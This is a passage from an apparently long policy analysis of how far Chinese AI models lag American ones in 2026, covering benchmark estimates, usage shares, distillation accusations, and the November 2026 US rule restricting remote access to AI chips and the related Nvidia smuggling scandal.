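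| CAISI | V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | under 3 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | at least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 |

The Artificial Analysis figure is based on K3's similarity to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's second estimate covers open-weight models from any country, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so comparing open models with closed ones is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones.

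The longest gap Epoch AI found was 14 months, which ended in May 2024 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The shortest was four months, which matches the time between OpenAI's first reasoning model and R1. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag was more than eight months.

Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's stricter test, CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and Mowshowitz's guess all give this figure by different methods. The lag had therefore shrunk since late 2025 but was probably still longer than in January 2025.

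### Why the methods disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a program in a different programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average made up mostly of tests like the first would put the models almost level.

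Developers can also train models to do well on published tests, which is harder with private ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. This helps explain why CAISI found a longer lag for V4 and GLM-5.2 than their makers did.

CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which enforces the chip controls, so it may have an interest in the answer. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to check that it was running V4 properly. Its equal weighting of subjects is more open to dispute, because hacking counted for as much as mathematics, and a customer who wants neither would weigh the results differently.

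Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends on a generous rule. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. There is also a third way to do the sum. The open models were on average 8 points behind on the index, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so

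8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, the least informative form. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so a small percentage gap can correspond to a long lag. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, in the same month that CAISI measured a lag of eight months. Changes in one organisation's figure are more useful. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for May as 9 percent. That figure fell to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, which supports the view that Chinese models gained ground in the first half of 2026. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

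The same lag in months can also correspond to different gaps in ability. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. But models released in those four months were much better. On CAISI's test of attacks on browser software, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored almost three times as high. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was about 3 points behind the best American model, while the best open models of early 2026 were 8 points behind.

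All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. American laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the real lead is probably longer. Epoch AI lists one example, an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but does not score it. If an American laboratory holds a model back for three months and a Chinese one releases its model immediately, a six-month gap between the releases means the Chinese laboratory is nine months behind.

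The release of Claude Opus 5 also suggests that American companies had stronger models they had not yet released. Anthropic released Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot announced K3, and it overtook K3 to top the Artificial Analysis ranking. Training such a model takes longer than a few days, so Opus 5 must have been nearly ready when K3 appeared. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, but they have less reason to, since they rely on open releases to win users.

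### Share of use

Chinese models gained far more in use than in relative capability. The clearest figures come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Taboga estimated the share of its traffic that went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US laboratories' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
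| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the year after R1, the four laboratories' share barely moved. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, as cheaper open-weight models improved. The laboratories' traffic still almost tripled in those six months. Over the whole period it grew nearly fortyfold, but they lost share because all other traffic grew more than 200-fold.

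The "everything else" includes Chinese models as well as models from other American and European companies and open-weight models from Google and OpenAI. But DeepSeek alone was approaching 20 percent of OpenRouter's traffic by early June 2026, and in October the updated V4.1-Flash became the most-used model there in the week after its release.

Token counts also overstate how much business moved. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, according to research cited by Taboga. At those prices, if closed models handled 23 percent of the tokens and open models the rest, closed models would still receive about 70 percent of the spending. Prices have changed since, so this is only a rough estimate.

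OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. Its customers are mostly developers who use it because it makes switching between models easy. Its figures leave out people who pay for chatbot subscriptions and businesses, such as banks, that have direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. These customers are slower to switch, and many need a supplier they can hold legally responsible. The 23 percent figure therefore probably understates American companies' share of all AI use by a wide margin. There are signs of switching outside OpenRouter, though. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

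The main attraction of Chinese models is their low cost. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on cost and performance. By the following April, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. A more capable model does not always attract more users. K2 Thinking was better than R1, but a month after its release it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

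### Better models from almost the same computing

Chinese laboratories stayed within a few months of the frontier without greatly increasing their training compute. Epoch AI estimates training compute for many of the models it scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
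| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

K2.5 used less than twice as much computing as V3 and scored 15 points higher. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which was six months older, while using about 1 percent as much computing. Epoch AI labels its figures for the two American models speculative, but even a fivefold error would leave a large difference.

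This is an example of the access effect. It happened partly because any Chinese laboratory could build on the methods in DeepSeek's papers. The figures don't show how much the laboratories gained this way and how much they gained by copying American models.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI told the House Select Committee in early 2025 that DeepSeek's employees had evaded its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models. In February 2026, according to Taboga's summary, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they were aimed at coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

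DeepSeek had fine-tuned its small distilled models on only 800,000 examples, so 3.4 million exchanges could teach a model a great deal. The subjects of those exchanges also match the areas in which K3's best reported results later came. But Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such data, and no court has examined the claims. Independent evidence would help, because Anthropic sells a competing product and has campaigned for tighter controls on China.

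American agencies later accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts cited by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, thought that greater efficiency, as well as copying, had helped China progress.

K3's weakness at hacking may be a sign that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. The Decoder, a German technology site, points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. A laboratory that trained on Claude's answers would therefore collect few examples of this skill, and its model would be strong on ordinary benchmarks but weak at attacks, as K3 was. The British and American testers had switched off these filters for the American models, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied. Alternatively, Moonshot may have spent little effort on teaching its model to break into computers.

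### Why copying works less well on long tasks

Taboga argues that distillation becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. The imitating model learns only from situations that the original model reached. After a mistake of its own, it may end up in a situation that none of its examples cover, with no guide to recovering.

Suppose the imitator departs from the original's course with probability e at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it does so at least once in a task of T steps is

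1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

With e = 0.01, an imitator is right 99 times out of 100. It will go off course in 9.6 percent of tasks with 10 steps (T = 10) and in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of tasks with 100 steps (T = 100).

A model trained by reinforcement learning also makes mistakes, but it has practised on the situations those mistakes lead to. If it recovers from nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of one it cannot correct falls to 0.001 per step, and to about 9.5 percent over 100 steps.

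The calculation probably exaggerates the problem. There are often several good ways to do a task, so a model that departs from the original's course has not always made an error. More importantly, a laboratory can copy first and then use reinforcement learning to teach its model to recover from errors, much as DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples before training it further. K3 came second in the test of long office projects, which would be surprising for a model that had only imitated others.

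Copying American models is also getting harder. A model's full chain of reasoning is the most useful thing to imitate, and DeepSeek had R1's when it distilled that model. American companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning, slow down accounts that seem to be extracting data, and try to break up the networks of intermediaries that such customers use. A follower can still start quickly from copied answers, but it must then do more of the reinforcement learning itself, which takes chips.

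The share of Chinese progress that depends on copying matters most if American companies slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes gains from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and Chinese researchers' use of American models. If that part is large, Chinese laboratories would slow down once there were no newer American models to learn from. The current lag would then be a poor guide to how soon they would overtake American companies that had stopped advancing.

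### Chips and the capacity to serve users

The reopening of H200 sales cannot explain why Chinese models gained ground in early 2026. Very few H200s had reached China by July, and by then DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot had trained V4, GLM-5.2 and K3. They must have relied on other chips, such as Chinese chips, rented or smuggled ones, and Nvidia hardware they already had.

Huawei's chips have been more useful for running models than for training them. DeepSeek had reportedly tried to train R1's successor on Huawei hardware before going back to Nvidia. Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, Cambricon, adopted V4, so customers could run it on Chinese hardware. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. That is 80% of the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler had given as Huawei's maximum output for 2025. If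 DeepSeek completes the centre, it will have far more chips than the cluster of just over 2,000 H800s that trained V3, although the number of chips alone does not show how well they will work together.

The shortage of computing power was easiest to see when a model became popular. Within days of announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted one. Any fast-growing company can run out of capacity, but K3 needed an unusual amount of computing power. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it generated about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for other models, at less than half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol.

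K3's slow output does not by itself prove a lack of chips, since GLM-5.2, also Chinese, was more than five times as fast. Moonshot had built a very large model that used a lot of tokens, and the company needed more hardware than it had. Its trouble still fits Sam Winter-Levy's prediction in early 2025 that chip controls would do more to limit how widely China could use AI than to stop it from training a good model. Releasing the weights openly partly gets around that limit, because companies elsewhere can run them on their own chips.

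By late November 2026, some observers expected the lag to grow. An AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), said that Chinese laboratories were still gaining on American ones, but that new American restrictions could slow them. Experts in the report said the restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to develop its own. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would be only slightly longer than the lag at the end of 2025.

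## Restrictions tightened again in 2026

While Washington was approving H200 sales to China, Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict such rentals, effective three days later. The rule also required licences to ship advanced chips to five countries that BIS considered likely transit points for diversion. By then Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his ties to a customer that American officials suspected of passing chips to China.

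### Controlling rented chips

BIS had long held that renting out a computer is not an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer in Beijing who runs a program on a server in Singapore receives the results, but the chip stays in Singapore. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 therefore had not stopped Chinese laboratories from renting H100s.

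The new rule mostly leaves that principle in place and regulates the supply of chips to the data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced AI chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, so it would cover one in Europe that provides significant computing to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

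Several provisions block obvious ways round the rule. If an operator connects several sites to work as a single system, BIS adds their computing power together. An operator that imports chips for local customers needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese company later. The usual exemption from American export rules for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. Operators can point out that BIS had told them for years that cloud computing was outside its rules.

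The rule exempts recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media service shows each user. This exemption may be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models.

### How much computing remains available

The rule defines significant computing as more than 12 million TPP. The number of chips that a data centre can devote to Chinese customers without a licence is therefore

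N = 12,000,000 / TPP per chip

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

This is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Framework would have let a small buyer import each year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s and have a combined TPP of 2.7 times the new threshold. V3's pre-training took about 54 days on those chips and would take about 146 days on 760 H200s running at the same average speed. The 760 H200s would need about 12 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that American companies had passed by 2025.

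The threshold would do much less to prevent a repeat of R1. DeepSeek reported that training R1 from V3 took 147,000 GPU-hours in total, which 760 chips could supply in eight days. A Chinese laboratory with a strong base model could therefore still rent enough computing power for reinforcement learning on that scale, although laboratories now spend far more on this stage than DeepSeek did.

A laboratory could also rent 760 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Chips that cannot exchange data quickly are of little use for a single large training run, but they can run small experiments or serve customers. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing frontier training than to limiting how many people use Chinese models.

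### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the customer has no connection with China. The rule says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also restores the older licence requirements for the countries that the 2023 rule covered.

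Customers headquartered in the United States, including their foreign subsidiaries, are exempt in the five countries as long as BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The American company cannot use the exemption to rent large clusters to Chinese laboratories, because the restriction on serving them applies everywhere.

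BIS also tightened its checks on the companies that make and package chips. They must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country of concern. TSMC had earlier made chips that ended up with Huawei, so orders from intermediaries were a known weakness in the controls.

One gap remains inside the United States. Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* for SemiAnalysis. Export controls apply poorly to these data centres because the chips never leave the country.

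### Models and their outputs

The same document formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Framework, as BIS had promised in May 2025. The repeal eliminated the legal category that the Framework had created for the weights of powerful closed models, so BIS removed a control on American models while adding controls on chips that could be used to train Chinese models.

None of the four main changes Morrison Foerster lists addresses distillation, even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. A company can copy a model's answers through an ordinary customer account, so limits on large clusters do little to stop the copying. The limits may still make the copied answers less useful, since a laboratory needs chips to train on them and then to improve the resulting model with reinforcement learning.

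The changes also don't restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. A customer in Brazil can still download Kimi K3 and run it on Nvidia chips, if those chips are available to the customer. The rule may even give Chinese laboratories another reason to release their weights, because it limits the computing they can rent to serve users themselves.

### What became of the H200 policy

The November rule left in place the January policy, under which BIS judges applications to sell H200s to China case by case. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), published four days after the rule, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on Nvidia's older chips. The January policy was therefore still in force in early December, although Nvidia had stopped shipping under it.

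Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November show that BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any chips were delivered.

The four buyers singled out in the committee's report are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Sales to them seem to conflict with the January rule's ban on military users, though being on the list does not prove that a company would give its chips to the military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three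 unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Beijing did more than Washington to keep these chips out of mainland China. Reuters reported in November, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $20,000 to $27,000 each, the chips would cost $12 billion to $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and very few chips had arrived before July. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high, or it includes chips that Nvidia had not recorded as sales to China.

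### How many chips reached China illegally

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They do not give a number of chips, but if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would supply 750,000 to 1 million. That is about as many as BIS approved for legal sale in the first half of 2026.

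SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips that leave factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and finds too few in the data centres. It also uses public trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this gap could have an innocent explanation, because Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, only China counts it as trade between Taiwan and China.

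The statistics show that many servers reach China through other countries, but not what is in them, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. SemiAnalysis infers from the prices that many of the servers contain AI chips. Shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers, and the average rose steeply in 2026. This is good evidence of illegal trade, because the January relaxation applied only to exports from the United States. Sending an advanced AI server from Malaysia to China would have required a licence that BIS would normally refuse.

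The amount visible in the statistics is much smaller than the headline estimate. SemiAnalysis puts it at at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a common eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips, which would need 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Some of the difference may come from earlier years, and SemiAnalysis believes even more chips reach China from the United States itself. But the estimate for the rest of the 1.5 gigawatts relies on private sources and an industry model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check it.

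Even the smaller figure weakens an argument Amodei made in January 2025, after R1, that smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. If SemiAnalysis is right, about $10 billion of chips passed through customs in a single year without being stopped, and they appeared in published statistics.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The best-known suspected route ran through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November after acknowledging a relationship with her.

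Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang, a day after President Trump called for it. Nvidia said information from senior government officials had left the board confident that his return posed no security risk. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that the government knew of nothing suggesting Huang had broken the law, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Nvidia's independent directors are continuing their own investigation.

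On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang in private for about 12 hours, and on 3 December he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia had long denied that its chips were being smuggled, but Huang conceded to senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He did not say how many. He said that Nvidia had followed the rules and could not control where its chips went after a sale.

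NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang also said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. These dates show that Nvidia had reasons for concern well before the scandal, but not that it knew of any smuggling when it made the sales.

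*Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares Huang's written statements for the two hearings. The second was more cautious. On Tuesday Huang wrote that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". By Thursday he had changed this to "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", which would remain true even if investigators proved that Megaspeed had diverted them. He also dropped a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export laws, and a warning that restricting American suppliers would give Huawei a protected home market.

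The table separates what someone has admitted or done from what officials only suspect, as of 4 December.

| Matter | Status |
|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Huang concedes it; the number is disputed |
| Megaspeed diverted chips | The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Companies in Southeast Asia took part | The Commerce Department has blacklisted seven, three of them with Megaspeed in their names |
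| Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence | American officials suspect it; China denies that she was involved in espionage |
| Jensen Huang gave her sensitive information | He denies it; the board's investigation continues |

Blacklisting is a government decision that needs less proof than a criminal conviction. Senators also want to know what the administration knew. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

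### Why the rule came in November

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The timing and the choice of countries support this. Huang resigned only days before BIS issued the rule, and three of the five countries it added are the ones where the Commerce Department blacklisted companies. BIS skipped the usual public comment period before a rule takes effect and will instead accept comments until 19 January 2027.

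The scandal probably determined when the administration acted, and perhaps how far it went, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials are unlikely to have drafted it in a few days, and Wiley calls it "long-awaited". The idea was also at least 19 months old. The House Select Committee on the CCP had asked for controls on remote access in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, and members of Congress had been promoting a bill on the subject since then.

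The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened in their experience. The administration did not explain the arrangement. The other agencies may have written the rule because BIS was under attack for its handling of H200 licences. BIS may also have announced their role to distance itself from a rule it had not wanted.

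Chinese progress in AI played only a small part in the official reasons. The announcement does not mention any Chinese model or laboratory. It says that cloud computing has made it easier to get round existing restrictions, and that controls on remote access should match those on shipping chips. But the text of the rule, Johnson reports, says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. This makes preventing better Chinese models a goal, as it was for the 2022 controls, regardless of how close those models have come to American ones.

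Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang by describing an AI race that the United States could not afford to lose. He called it intolerable that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up model development (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was more concerned about the Chinese army using American technology.

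Evidence that chips were escaping existing controls explains the rule better than the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does. If the gap had been the main cause, BIS would probably have tightened controls in the summer, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. K3 appeared two days after Kessler defended his department's export policy in Congress, but BIS waited another four months. Chinese progress did make lawmakers care more about where the chips went.

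### Whether the rule helps Huawei

The main objection is that developers who lose access to Nvidia's chips will move their software to Huawei's. Nvidia had used the same argument in favour of selling chips to China, until Huang left it out of his Senate statement. Renting also had an advantage for the United States over H200 sales, because the chips stayed outside China and Washington could press the operator to cut a customer off.

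Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute makes this argument in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running trained models. In June, Huawei and China Mobile's Hubei branch tested a system using such chips on a live telephone network, with the kind of long inputs that benefit especially from the H200's fast memory. A test by a state-owned company and its supplier is weak evidence of how well the chips would perform elsewhere, but it shows where they are likely to start replacing Nvidia's.

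Chen is less confident about training, which requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. He expects the H20s and H200s that Chinese companies already own to meet their current needs for six to 12 months, and thinks the main difficulty will come when they need larger clusters for their next flagship models. Supporters of the rule could cite this as a sign that it will work, since its stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models.

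They can also reply that Beijing had decided long before November to replace American chips. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and restricted imports of the H200 in 2026, even though Washington was willing to allow sales of both. By September, DeepSeek had reportedly already planned its large Huawei data centre. The rule gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to switch, but much of the switching would have happened without it.

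The disagreement is partly about whether the United States gains by slowing Chinese laboratories now, even though this speeds China's shift to domestic chips. The answer depends on how quickly Huawei can expand production and on whether delaying Chinese training by a year or two matters as much as Amodei thinks.

### Costs for the five countries

The rule affected companies in Southeast Asia almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects.

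Some of these operators had built their businesses on Chinese demand, which is what the rule was meant to stop, but others must wait for licences even though they had no Chinese customers. Chen expects delays to projects in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The exemption for American companies adds to the complaint because it favours them over local competitors, regardless of how carefully each checks its customers.

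The administration had made a similar complaint about its predecessor's AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025, when BIS announced the end of the framework and objected that it gave dozens of friendly countries second-class status. The November rule gives five countries that status. BIS says it will also watch for other governments that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting as possible penalties.

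Its defenders can answer that five countries are far fewer than the Framework's middle tier, and that a licence requirement is not a ban. They also have specific evidence for four of the five countries. The unusually expensive servers came to China from Indonesia and Malaysia, and the blacklisted companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. None of this evidence concerns Brazil, so the case for including it is harder to judge.

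### Beijing's response

China's Commerce Ministry said that the new measures undermined market rules and destabilized semiconductor supply chains, Global Times reported. Experts quoted by the newspaper called the scandal a pretext and said Washington had wanted tighter controls long before Huang resigned. The history of the remote-access proposal partly supports their claim, although the same administration had spent much of the year approving chip sales to China.

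Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, described American policy as a cycle in which Washington relaxes its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. This unpredictability gives a Chinese company planning a data centre that will run for five years a reason to buy domestic chips, even when American ones are better and legally available.

### The bills on remote access and chipmaking equipment

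Two of the bills before Congress would extend the restrictions further. The Remote Access Security Act would cover much of what the November rule does, but on a firmer legal basis. BIS can regulate rented computing only indirectly, through the chips, and its own opinions from 2009 and 2014 complicate its legal position. A law could give BIS explicit authority over the rental itself. It would also be harder to undo than a rule, which a later administration could rescind as easily as this one rescinded the Diffusion Framework.

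The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment that American companies already may not sell there. It is the most direct answer to the objection that chip controls help Huawei. If Chinese companies replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, their computing power will be limited by how many chips Chinese factories can make, which depends on foreign equipment. The bill's weakness is that it needs the cooperation of governments whose companies would lose sales.

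Neither bill was law as of 4 December 2026. Hanson reports that Congress could attach some of the export-control proposals to a defence package at the end of the year. The administration was reportedly also considering its own limits on chipmaking equipment and on the memory chips used in AI systems.
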